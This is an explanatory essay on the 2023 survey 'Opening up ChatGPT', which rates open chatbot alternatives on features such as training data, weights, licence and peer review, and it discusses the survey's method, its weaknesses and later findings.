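# "Opening up ChatGPT" (2023): a survey of how open the alternatives to ChatGPT were

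## What was the paper, and why did its authors want open alternatives to ChatGPT?

*Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), by Andreas Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Mark Dingemanse, is a six-page survey of chatbots that their makers described as open. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without publishing the model or the data behind it. By mid-2023, companies, volunteers and research groups had released at least 15 alternatives, but they had very different ideas of what "open" required of them. The authors judged each alternative on 13 features, from training data to licence, and concluded that openness comes in degrees.

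All three worked at Radboud University's Centre for Language Studies in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Radboud's profile of Liesenfeld lists a background in natural language processing, field research and macroeconomics. Dingemanse is a linguist who wrote his doctoral thesis on sound symbolism in Siwu, a language of Ghana, and later studied why language technology has trouble with the small words that keep a conversation going, according to Radboud University's *Mark Dingemanse appointed Professor of AI* (2025). Lopez appears with both on the team page of the European Open-Source AI Index, the database that grew out of the survey. They submitted the paper in April 2023 and presented it that July in Eindhoven, at the ACM conference on Conversational User Interfaces.

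"Opening up ChatGPT" aimed to sketch the main dimensions for assessing the openness of large language models, describe the state of the art in open chatbots, and contribute to a platform that would track openness as new systems came out.

### How developers built a chatbot in 2023

A chatbot like ChatGPT is trained in several stages. Developers first train a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that are needed to run the model. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it to respond to requests as a chatbot does, typically with examples of requests and suitable answers. One form of tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the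 outputs people prefer. Annotators compare outputs, developers turn their preferences into a function that scores new outputs, and more training pushes the model towards high scores.

Each round produces something that a developer can publish or keep private, independently of the rest: the text, the code, the base model's weights, the annotators' judgements, the weights after tuning. BLOOM, a base model from a large research collaboration, came with a documented 1.6-terabyte collection of text and code in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA base models but described their training data only as "publicly available". Even a team that publishes everything it did to tune LLaMA cannot disclose LLaMA's training data, because the team doesn't know what was in it.

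OpenAI disclosed none of this for ChatGPT, except for a paper that outlined the RLHF method without the data. Users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Liesenfeld and colleagues care especially about the RLHF data because much of the human labour goes into it and they think RLHF is a large part of what makes these systems persuasive. People seem highly susceptible to fluent, interactive text, and researchers who want to know why need to see what the annotators rewarded.

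### The case against proprietary systems

Liesenfeld and colleagues begin their argument with the history of science. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, owed its strength to 3.2 million images that people had labelled for a dataset by Princeton computer scientists. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have openly deposited structures for half a century. AlphaFold's later history supports their case. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* recounts that Alphabet's subsidiaries published AlphaFold3 without its code and released the code about six months later under strong licensing restrictions, although public money had paid for most of the data.

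Openness was never the norm in AI research, though. The authors cite a 2018 survey in which Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo checked 400 papers. About a third shared their test data, 8% shared source code, and only one shared its training, validation and test sets along with its results.

Secrecy also makes a company's claims hard to judge. In a later Radboud University announcement, Dingemanse gave the example of a model that "passes the bar exam". Whether that is impressive depends on its training data, since a model trained on the material is in effect taking an open-book exam.

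The paper charges in one sentence, relying on citations for support, that proprietary systems let companies mask exploitative labour practices, privacy implications and murky copyright situations. Dingemanse was blunter in Radboud University's *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, where he said that closedness had allowed OpenAI to hide exploitative labour. Outsiders cannot check who labelled the data and on what terms, or whose writing and personal details went into it, unless the developer tells them. Even a little knowledge of the data can make a lawsuit possible. OpenAI had trained Codex, its model for writing code, mainly on public GitHub repositories. In November 2022 the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, alleging that Copilot, a product based on Codex, reproduced developers' code without attribution, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills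 its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported.

### The Codex shutdown

Codex is also the paper's main example of what Liesenfeld and colleagues call user lock-in, where a proprietary system is easy to start using but leaves its users dependent on decisions they have no part in. OpenAI had offered Codex as a free, limited beta since 2021. On Monday 20 March 2023, it announced that it would stop serving the model that Thursday. Users couldn't keep a copy because nobody outside the company had the weights. The authors estimate that the decision made at least 100 research papers harder to reproduce.

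That number is a rough estimate. Its footnote cites a search of a database of language-technology papers for "openai-davinci-002", which is not quite the name of any Codex model (the main one was code-davinci-002) and could also match papers on text-davinci-002, a general-purpose model that OpenAI left running. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reached a similar count, finding 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, which it called a likely undercount. A mention in an abstract does not prove that a result depends on the model, but "about a hundred" seems fair. The same article explains that a newer model is no substitute because a researcher who reruns an experiment on it and gets a different answer can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model has changed.

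OpenAI restored access for researchers after a wave of criticism. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "we will continue to support it for researchers", and that a spokesperson pointed out that Codex had been a free beta with heavy limits on use from the start. Researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided who qualified, and the offer ran for a limited, unspecified period. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June, so the model was still running that summer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives code-davinci-002 a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024. The restored access therefore lasted a little over nine months. Liesenfeld and colleagues submitted their paper a month after Altman's reversal but do not mention it, which makes the loss of access sound more final than it was in 2023.

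OpenAI has since adopted minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It still retires models routinely. It scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the model families behind ChatGPT when the paper came out, to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 list gives GPT-4.1 a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, which appears to be three months' notice instead of the required six.

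Downloadable weights would solve most of this problem, but *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* points out that an exact rerun may also depend on the surrounding software, the hardware and the settings for sampling text. The paper does not go so far as to advise scientists against closed models, which often perform better.

### What the authors did not claim

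Liesenfeld and colleagues argue that openness makes original research possible and lets outsiders hold developers to account for their data and models. But they also say that openness "is not the full solution". Open data will not undo the harm of deploying a language model thoughtlessly, and it does not settle whether a developer may scrape copyrighted text from the internet. They don't treat more chatbots as the goal, and they write that understanding these systems better could lead to a call for "responsibly limited technology", an idea they take partly from the philosopher Ivan Illich.

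### Is safety a pretext for secrecy?

In a parenthesis, Liesenfeld and colleagues reject AI safety, the best-known argument for secrecy. They write that companies like OpenAI sometimes use "AI safety" as a pretext for keeping their systems closed, and that this is hard to take seriously while the companies' own public products do evident harm. In Radboud University's announcement, Dingemanse added that talk of existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, distracts from present harms such as confabulation, bias and floods of spam.

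OpenAI had given some grounds for suspicion. In its technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training method and dataset construction, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave The Verge the same two reasons in an interview quoted on downes.ca. When a policy serves both profit and safety, an outsider cannot tell how much safety influenced the decision. Still, the parenthesis is a weak argument, because a company can have both a selfish motive and a sound reason, and the harm a hosted chatbot does is not evidence that releasing its weights would cause no further harm.

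The worry about added harm comes from the developer's loss of control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse, ban a user, or switch the model off, as OpenAI did with Codex. It can't do any of this with copies on other people's machines. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), stresses that developers cannot contain such a model after release and that others can fine-tune it to get around its built-in safeguards.

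This mattered less in 2023, when the open alternatives were weaker. By November 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The full report of February 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). Keeping weights private gives only partial protection, since the November update also says that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. The narrowing gap in capability is also evidence of opportunity for misuse, not a measure of actual harm. But the objection is serious in 2026, and calling it a "pretext" does not answer it.

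The authors' better reply is that disclosure lets researchers audit a dataset and document its problems, which they cannot do if a company will not describe its data. Liesenfeld and colleagues note that such audits have sometimes led to a dataset's retraction.

This reply and the objection are largely about different things. *Unbundling AI Openness* argues that weights, training data and architecture each have their own consequences for security and accountability. A malicious user needs the weights, and a developer cannot recall them once they are released. A description of the training data, or an account of who did the annotation and what they were paid, gives that user very little. Detailed training recipes are a harder case, since they might help a well-funded group build a dangerous model of its own. Still, safety is a poor reason to disclose nothing about training data, because a company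 that sincerely fears misuse could withhold its weights and publish much of what the authors ask for.

The separation also creates a problem for the authors. Accountability mostly requires disclosure, but their most vivid example, Codex, concerns access to model weights. Even complete documentation would not have let anyone rerun those experiments after the shutdown. Reproducibility therefore does conflict with safety, and how to resolve that conflict presumably depends on how dangerous the particular model is.

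Developers have tended to do the opposite, releasing weights without disclosing their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Releasing weights without data carries the risk that critics of openness worry about, and it leaves auditors without the data they need.

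### Does openness spread power?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) share the authors' distrust of large companies but raise a different objection. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they grant that open AI offers transparency, lets people reuse and extend existing models and, at its most open, allows some oversight and experimentation. But they deny that openness by itself disturbs the concentration of power in the industry, because building large models also takes computing power, data, labour and development frameworks, which publishing a model does not provide. They argue that talk of openness often makes concentration worse, much as large technology companies co-opted many traditional open-source projects.

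The hope they are attacking was common in 2023. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which the Radboud authors cite, Irene Solaiman called avoiding the concentration of power one of the most prominent arguments for giving people access to AI systems. Later evidence on computing power supports the sceptics. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power yields better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Universities have fallen far behind. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* cites the AI Index Report 2025, which counted 55 notable models from industry and none from academia.

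Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of open-model downloads before late 2022, after which their share fell steeply. Among models less than a year old, between August 2024 and August 2025, unaffiliated developers took 33.8% of downloads, Chinese developers 17.1% and American developers 15.8%. Openness evidently let many more people adapt and redistribute models. Download counts don't show who owns the data centres, though, and Longpre and colleagues also suspect that the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models may be starting a new consolidation.

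In the 2023 paper, Liesenfeld and colleagues promise that open systems "lessen reliance on corporate whims", and that claim survives this objection. Once a laboratory has downloaded a model's weights, no company can take the model away on three days' notice. The laboratory still cannot train a rival to it. Liesenfeld and colleagues do complain of a "Compute Divide" between universities and the few firms that can afford to train large models, but they do not promise that openness would close it.

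## How does the paper measure openness?

Liesenfeld and colleagues rate each of the 13 features as open, partial or closed, based on what a chatbot's developers have published. They do not test how well the chatbots perform.

### Choosing the systems

To be included, a system had to combine a large language model (LLM), the base model, with RLHF, as ChatGPT does, and its developers had to aim for openness and transparency. The openness condition ruled out Google's Bard, which was as proprietary and undocumented as ChatGPT. The authors also excluded products that only passed requests to an OpenAI model, and gave Microsoft's Bing as an example. They included small and unfinished projects if these were open, sufficiently documented and under an open-source licence. They found the 15 projects through academic search engines and public code repositories, and all had appeared within about six months.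 The paper gives no search terms, so another team could not repeat the search exactly.

The survey only included systems that were already fairly open, so it can be used to compare chatbots that aim for openness, but not to judge how open chatbots are in general. When Liesenfeld and Dingemanse extended the method to 46 systems in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they changed the criterion for inclusion and searched the web for systems whose makers advertised them as open source. This suits a study of open-washing better, because it includes systems whose claim to be open source may be false.

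"Opening up ChatGPT" applies the RLHF condition loosely. Several projects had tuned their models on synthetic data. The makers of one such dataset, Baize, had ChatGPT converse with itself, starting from questions people had posted online. Liesenfeld and colleagues concede that this "stretches the definition", since the human labour enters only through the model that generated the text. BLOOMZ, one of the two systems at the top of their list, stretches it in another way. The BigScience collaboration made BLOOMZ by instruction-tuning its own model, BLOOM, on xP3, a collection of prompts and datasets covering 16 language-processing tasks, which didn't require anyone to rank the model's outputs.

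The authors later adjusted the "RL" label. They noted in the live table, a public web table of judgements that they kept updating after publication, that "RL" could refer to other kinds of fine-tuning, and the 2024 paper defines the features in terms of instruction tuning. The judgements still cover different kinds of tuning data: Open Assistant, a volunteer project, is rated "open" for data that a crowd of people produced, and WizardLM, from Microsoft and Peking University, is rated "open" for synthetic data. Only Open Assistant's data is of much use to a researcher studying the human annotation that the authors wanted to make visible.

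### The features

The 2023 paper lists its features by name and refers readers to an online repository for the details. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse give fuller definitions in their appendix, which describes what counts as open, partial and closed for each feature.

Five features concern availability:

- **Open code:** the source code for processing the data and for training the model.
- **LLM data:** the datasets used to train the base model.
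- **LLM weights:** the weights of the base model.
- **RLHF data:** the datasets used in tuning.
- **RLHF weights:** the weights of the final, tuned model.

In general, an item is rated "open" if outsiders can inspect all of it, and "partial" if they can inspect only some of it or only under limits. For the base model's weights to be rated "open", the appendix also requires the training procedure to be fully open to inspection. The authors don't seem to have enforced this. Mistral AI's Mistral 7B-Instruct is rated "open" for base weights in the live table, although its code is only partly open and its training data is closed.

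The documentation group has six features in the 2023 paper:

- **License:** the terms on which others may use the system.
- **Code:** documentation good enough for someone else to replicate, extend or modify the code.
- **Architecture:** an account of how the developers built, trained and evaluated the system, including the hardware it needs.
- **Preprint:** an archived paper, not necessarily peer-reviewed, that covers all parts of the system.
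- **Paper:** a peer-reviewed publication with the same coverage.
- **Data sheet:** a structured document on how the developers collected and curated their data.

Two more concern access:

- **Package:** a versioned release in a public software index, such as the Python Package Index. Code that is merely on GitHub counts as partial.
- **API:** unrestricted access for other software. A commercial or restricted API counts as partial.

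Liesenfeld and colleagues give explicit criteria for rating only one feature, the licence. They rate licensing as open if a true open-source licence covers the whole system, partial if it is less permissive or covers only part of the system, and closed if it is non-open or unclear.

After publication, the authors added a fourteenth feature, the model card, a standard document that describes a model's architecture, training and evaluation. They also moved the licence out of the documentation group. The live table listed it under availability, as DeepLearning.AI's *How Open Are Open Models?* confirms, while the 2024 appendix lists it under access. The move doesn't affect the scores, because the groups have no weight of their own.

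Changes to the licence rule matter more, because they can move a system between partial and open on this feature without its developer changing anything. The 2024 appendix counts two kinds of licence as fully open: those approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which forbid certain harmful uses. If a system has several licences, the most restrictive one determines the rating. For the same rating, the European Open Source AI Index now requires OSI-approved licences throughout, including for the data.

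### How a judgement is made

Judges use only what a system's makers have published, according to the 2024 appendix. Anyone may propose a judgement and must attach evidence, usually a link to documentation, a preprint or source code. A domain expert reviews the proposal before it goes into the table. In the live table, each cell linked to its evidence and showed the authors' notes when a reader hovered over it.

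The authors then add up the judgements on 14 features, counting each "open" as 1, each "partial" as 0.5 and each "closed" as 0, so the maximum openness score is 14. ChatGPT, included as a closed reference point, scores 0.5 for a partial judgement on its preprint. These point values appear in the live table and the 2024 paper. The text of the 2023 paper mentions projects that "top our list" but doesn't explain how the authors ordered it.

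### BLOOMZ and Llama 2 Chat, feature by feature

Meta announced Llama 2 in July 2023 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", too late to be included in the 2023 paper. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse later compared it with BLOOMZ to demonstrate the method. The judgements below come from the last version of the live table, and the reasons come mostly from that comparison.

| Feature | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 Chat |
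|---|---|---|
| Open code | Open: code for training, tuning and running | Closed: only scripts for running the model |
| Base model data | Open: documented in great detail | Closed: a vague reference to "publicly available sources" |
| Base model weights | Open: free to download | Partial: behind a consent form |
| Tuning data | Open: the xP3 collection | Closed: over a million human comparisons, none disclosed |
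| Tuned weights | Partial | Partial: on request |
| Licence | Partial: Apache 2.0 for the code, RAIL for the weights | Closed: Meta's own licence |
| Code documentation | Open: thorough and maintained | Closed: no source code to document |
| Architecture | Open: papers, code and recipes | Partial: scattered across websites and a preprint |
| Preprint | Open: several, detailed on data and tuning | Partial: one, vague on both |
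| Peer-reviewed paper | Open: several | Closed: none |
| Model card | Open: detailed, with cross-references | Partial: minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Data sheet | Open | Closed: none |
| Package | Closed: none | Closed: none |
| API | Open | Partial: behind a sign-up form |
| **Score** | **11 open, 2 partial: 12.0** | **6 partial: 3.0** |

The "partial" rating for BLOOMZ's tuned weights looks wrong. In the 2024 paper, the authors write that BigScience made these weights "openly available", and Dingemanse (2024) repeats this in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index. The Index links to the weights on Hugging Face and lists no restriction under the feature for tuned weights. The use restrictions in the RAIL licence are a poor explanation for the lost half point, because licensing is a separate feature. Rating the weights "open" would raise BLOOMZ's score to 12.5, level with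 OLMo 7B Instruct at the top of the table.

The licence judgement for BLOOMZ also doesn't match the 2024 rule. Under that rule, BLOOMZ should count as fully open, because Apache 2.0 is an OSI-approved licence and RAIL is acceptable. It was rated "partial" under the 2023 rule, which treats RAIL as less permissive than a true open-source licence. With both judgements changed, BLOOMZ would score 13.0 and lead the table. A gap of half a point or a point between two systems can evidently depend on how the authors interpret their own definitions.

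BLOOMZ is at least as open as Llama 2 Chat on every feature, so Llama 2 Chat could not rank above it however the features were weighted.

### What a total hides

Most pairs of systems are harder to rank. Microsoft's Phi 3 Instruct and BELLE, a chatbot that KE Technologies built on LLaMA and BLOOMZ, both score 6.0. Phi 3 is open on its tuned weights, licence, architecture, model card and API, and partial on its preprint and package. Microsoft discloses neither the base model's training data nor the tuning data. BELLE is open on its code, architecture and preprint, and partial on six other features, including both kinds of training data. Its licence is closed. A company building a product would prefer Phi 3, while a researcher tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data would get further with BELLE.

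If the two data features counted double, Phi 3 would stay at 6.0, because it scores zero on both, and BELLE would rise to 7.0. The value of a "partial" is also a choice. If it were worth a quarter of a point instead of a half, with equal weights, Phi 3 would score 5.5 and BELLE 4.5. Neither adjustment is unreasonable, but they rank the two systems in opposite orders.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that they chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency, and that "different choices are possible". They suggest giving the training data or the tuning more weight when it is important to know about them. They also expect companies to lobby for more weight on whatever is easiest to disclose. Liesenfeld and colleagues present the total as only one way to use the judgements, which prospective users can also consult individually. This helps anyone who opens the data and recomputes the scores,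 but does little for someone who sees only the ranking.

Weighting the features equally also favours some things over others, because the features overlap. A developer who publishes no source code loses a point for the code and inevitably another for its documentation. A preprint and a peer-reviewed paper together count for as much as the training data for both the base model and the tuned model. That seems the wrong balance if the aim is to let outsiders audit a system.

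A later survey suggests that equal weighting poorly matches what researchers think openness consists of. For *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2024 framework to systems that generate music and asked 110 people connected with music-information research to rate each feature's relevance from 1 to 5. Source code, training data and model weights each had a median of 5. The software package and the API each had a median of 3, and 31% of respondents rejected the proposed standard for an API. Batlle-Roca and colleagues therefore count code, data and weights double in their score and treat a package or a user-oriented application as a desirable extra outside it. The respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America, and they were judging music models, so their answers don't settle how to weight features for chatbots.

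The package is the oddest feature because it makes a system easier to install but reveals nothing new about it. A developer can publish everything without making one. The feature also affects the top of the ranking, because OLMo has a package and BLOOMZ does not. Without it, BLOOMZ would lead by 12.0 to 11.5.

The case for including peer review is stronger. Liesenfeld and colleagues regard it as an important, if sometimes flawed, check on quality, and they argue that developers who habitually bypass it escape critical scrutiny. The paper's title lists transparency and accountability alongside openness as things to track, and peer review belongs with accountability. But a paper does not disclose more simply because a conference has accepted it. Review also takes time, so the feature counts against new systems whatever their developers have published.

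### How far to trust the judgements

Words like "some" and "comprehensive" are imprecise, and two careful people could easily disagree about whether a model card gives partial or comprehensive insight. The usual check is to have two people judge the same systems independently and report how often they agree. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 paper reports such a check.

"Opening up ChatGPT" relies on the public to correct its judgements. Liesenfeld and colleagues keep them in open files on GitHub, where anyone can raise an issue or propose an edit for review. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that a rival measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, does not open its individual data points to challenge. Public evidence is a real strength, and without it readers could not question the "partial" rating for BLOOMZ's tuned weights. But correction depends on somebody noticing an error, and people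 are more likely to check famous systems than obscure ones. The BLOOMZ rating was still "partial" when Liesenfeld and colleagues stopped updating the table.

Judgements also go out of date. The paper rates BLOOMZ's API "open", but by August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index noted that the service was paused.

The measure's most serious weakness is in how it scores training data, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse care about most. Their definition of "open" requires that all the data be open for inspection, yet they write that even the most open models they surveyed "only describe what data was used" and do not share it directly. An "open" in the data column may therefore mean only that the data is well described. They add that such descriptions often give little detail on how developers processed the data, and that complex training procedures make it even harder to trace what went in. They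 say of their own assessment that "we are only scraping the surface here".

An OSI representative pressed this point on the organisation's forum, in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Pythia-Chat-Base-7B, from the company Together, was rated "open" for its data, but as far as he could tell the tuning data consisted of links to Google Drive folders. Such links can go dead, and they don't identify the exact version a developer used. OLMo's model card named its tuning datasets but not their versions. The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia base models, had been public until a copyright complaint led its hosts to take it down, though copies still circulated.

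Dingemanse replied, "You're not wrong." He said that he and his colleagues had considered splitting the data feature into three, covering whether developers describe their data, whether they release it and how they license it, but decided that their team was too small and the work too much of a side project for language scientists. He also said that the project was meant to describe the field, not to define what should count as open source. That is fair, but a description is less informative when one word covers both a downloadable dataset and a thorough account of one. The three-way split would have been the most useful refinement of the scheme because each part matters to a different user. An auditor needs the data itself, and a company worried about lawsuits needs to know the licence.

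In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) argue that frameworks like the 2024 one examine the properties of a release, such as its licence and model card, and not whether people can do anything with it. Adding another column would not fix this. One obstacle is computing power, which Widder and colleagues also stress. Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and data of a model for a minority dialect to give its speakers more control over their technology. If the speakers don't know that they can download and change the model, or can't maintain it without the organisation's help, the release fails in its purpose even though it scores very well for openness.

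BLOOMZ illustrates the problem. Its base model has 176 billion parameters, and Dingemanse conceded on the forum that very few parties have the computing power to retrain such a model, even with everything BigScience has published. Paris and Rismani are right that a high score does not show that a release has empowered anyone. But their alternative requires knowing who will use a system, for what and with what resources, and the answer would differ for every group of users. Anyone with a web browser can check whether a developer has published its training code, which made it a sensible thing to measure for three people surveying a field that was producing several new systems a month.

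## What did the survey find, and do its findings still hold?

Two projects ranked as the most open in June 2023, xmtf and Open Assistant. The first came from the BigScience collaboration, was sponsored by the company Hugging Face, and covers two families of instruction-tuned models, BLOOMZ and mT0. Open Assistant, from the volunteer organisation LAION, offered a graphical interface and a website where people could contribute tuning data. Liesenfeld and colleagues counted both among a handful of projects in which a larger organisation tried to match ChatGPT's features with an open system.

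The remaining projects were small. Their developers tuned someone else's base model and published the source code, usually without an API or any other interface. Some had good documentation, and some used only open base models. "Opening up ChatGPT" describes these projects as valuable for learning how such systems work, even if they performed worse.

"Opening up ChatGPT" also reports that several projects turned out less open than they seemed, many of them "merely wrappers of closed models". The survey's own rules excluded wrappers, so this presumably describes candidates that were rejected.

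The survey's more important findings concern four recurring problems: inherited data, undisclosed tuning data, synthetic data and a lack of peer review. Readers can follow each one in the live table, whose last version includes models from July 2024 and rates 45 systems besides ChatGPT.

### Inherited data

In 2023, many projects inherited undocumented data from their base models, much of it scraped from the web and "often of dubious legality". This was still normal a year later. In the last live table, the base model's training data is open for 10 of the 45 systems, partly open for 11 and closed for 24. The base model's weights were much easier to get, with at least partial access for 41 of the 45 systems.

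Seventeen of the systems are tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA or Llama 2 models or of a Mistral model, and none of them is open on base data. Open Assistant, Databricks' Dolly and Together's Pythia-Chat-Base are all open on that feature, because they started from the Pythia models, whose makers had documented their data. A small team's result on base data therefore depends almost entirely on which base model it picks.

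The ratings for base data are not quite consistent. Five systems used the first LLaMA as their only base model, so Meta's disclosures were the same for all of them. "Opening up ChatGPT" nevertheless rated Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM-7B "partial" but StableVicuna and Stanford Alpaca "closed".

The pattern continued after the authors moved their work to the European Open Source AI Index. In a note on a new model, the Index (2025) reported that most additions ranked around the middle, often because they built on Llama or Mistral models that were themselves not very open.

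### Tuning data, human and synthetic

At best half of the 15 projects shared their tuning data in 2023. In the last live table, 16 of 45 projects (36%) shared all of it, 10 shared some and 19 shared none. Counting partial sharing raises the figure to 58%, so the finding has roughly held.

Tuning data has since become more open relative to base data. Liesenfeld and colleagues found that most projects gave access to some aspects of the base model's data, while the tuning data was "more elusive". By 2024, developers were more likely to fully disclose their tuning data than their base data, and less likely to withhold it entirely. Blankvoort likewise writes in *How to assess openness of training data*, a July 2026 guide for the Index, that a model's tuning data is often public while its base data stays proprietary.

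Synthetic data probably explains much of this. A developer can have a chatbot generate thousands of sample conversations and publish them without paying annotators. Of the 16 systems that shared all their tuning data, the live table labels seven as using synthetic data, wholly or in part. Seven is an undercount, because the table doesn't label the Orca data behind Intel's NeuralChat as synthetic, though it describes "Orca-style" data that way elsewhere. Across all 45 systems, the label appears 16 times, and for another 12 systems the researchers could not establish what the tuning data was.

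So the increase in shared tuning data is worth less than it looks, because much of it reveals nothing about human annotators' judgements.

Liesenfeld and colleagues warned that nobody knew the consequences of using synthetic data at scale. Synthetic data has since become common, even in the most open systems. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, is fully open on nearly all of the Index's measures, and its makers published the base model's training data. But they used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Math as a "teacher" to improve its mathematics. Liesenfeld and colleagues had rated an earlier Qwen model, version 1.5, closed on both kinds of training data. Researchers can read the text that Qwen 2.5 Math generated for YuLan-Mini, but if Alibaba has disclosed no more about this model than about version 1.5, they can't trace that text to the data Qwen was trained on, which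 is the inheritance problem one step further back.

### Falcon and Baize

The survey's most concrete example of a legal problem also involves synthetic data. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi tuned its popular Falcon-40B-Instruct model on Baize, the collection of conversations that ChatGPT had with itself. Baize's makers allowed only research use, but TII advertised the Falcon family as ready for "research and commercial utilization". Liesenfeld and colleagues call this a "direct violation" of Baize's terms.

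Baize's licences do conflict. In the project's README file, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Baize's makers put their code under the GPL-3.0 licence, which permits commercial use. But they restricted the model weights and data to research and wrote that commercial use was "strictly prohibited". On Hugging Face, Project Baize labelled the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model CC BY-NC 4.0, which also rules out commercial use.

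The model card, TII's *Falcon-40B-Instruct*, lists Baize as the tuning data and Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, as the licence. According to the change log in TII's *falcon-40b-instruct* repository, TII replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0 on 31 May 2023, a week before *Opening up ChatGPT* consulted TII's website. At least one prospective user noticed the problem. In *Is this model commercially usable?*, on the model's discussion page, AayushShah pointed to the Baize restriction and concluded that, in theory, the model could not be used commercially.

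"Direct violation" is still too strong for the evidence. TII used the data to train a model and then gave the model away. Neither licence settles the legal question of whether a restriction on a dataset carries over to weights trained on it. Baize's makers don't seem to have minded, since their README lists two Falcon models among its "community models" and praises Falcon as the state of the art. But a link in a README doesn't grant a commercial licence, and a company that relied on Apache 2.0 alone would have missed the restriction.

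In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues also use "open" loosely, calling LLaMA "an open-source large language model" although Meta had offered it only to researchers.

The live table doesn't show this conflict. It rates Falcon-40B-Instruct's licence "open", the same rating a model without the conflict would get. "Opening up ChatGPT" had exposed the conflict, but its licence feature covers only the terms a developer attaches to a release, not the terms attached to what went into it. Blankvoort now warns that a rigorous assessment can't take a dataset's licensing claims at face value, and that developers often claim their models are fully open while obscuring parts of the models' tuning history.

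### Peer review

None of the 15 systems had a peer-reviewed paper in June 2023. That changed in July, when Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published the BLOOMZ paper, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite it in their 2024 paper.

The finding that peer-reviewed papers were rare remained true of the field as a whole for much longer. In the last live table, only BLOOMZ and OpenChat, a model from Tsinghua University, are rated open for peer-reviewed papers. ChatGLM-6B is rated partial, and the other 42 systems have none. Preprints were far more common, covering at least part of 27 systems. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse complain that companies had largely replaced reviewed papers with blog posts containing "cherry-picked examples", or with preprints that gave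 minimal detail.

OpenChat's rating is hard to reconcile with the 2024 definition, which requires reviewed papers to cover the whole system, including its data. The same table lists both OpenChat's base data and its tuning data as closed. Either the judges were generous or OpenChat's paper describes data that its makers did not release.

The 2023 results were partly due to how new the projects were. The live table listed no reviewed paper for OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMo's entry in the European Open Source AI Index now links to reviewed papers from ACL 2024 and COLM 2025, a conference on language models. It also links to the base model's training data, the tuning data and the code, so current OLMo models have overcome the three main shortcomings that "Opening up ChatGPT" found in 2023, though they remain exceptions.

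### Was everything more open than ChatGPT?

In 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues wrote that all the projects they surveyed were "significantly more open than ChatGPT". A year later, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that some systems were "barely more open" than ChatGPT.

The first result followed partly from the eligibility rules, which excluded anything as closed as ChatGPT. But the rules did not guarantee a wide gap, and the gap seems to have been real. In the last live table, ChatGPT scores 0.5, while Stanford Alpaca and Koala, the least open systems from before the June 2023 snapshot, each score 4.0. Nine systems score below 4.0, and all nine were released after the snapshot. Four of them are Llama 2 Chat and models that other teams built on Llama 2. The lowest of the nine, Xwin-LM, scores 1.0.

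The 2024 survey's findings differed partly because the field had changed. Meta published Llama 2's weights, said almost nothing about its data and still called it open source, and many other companies did the same. The survey's new criterion for inclusion also affected the results.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat (from the research group LLM360) came close to full openness, while roughly the bottom third of the 40 text generators offered little beyond their weights. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Nature's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) printed an extract covering six systems. BLOOMZ and OLMo were rated open on base data, and the four systems from Mistral, Microsoft, Google and Meta were rated closed on it.

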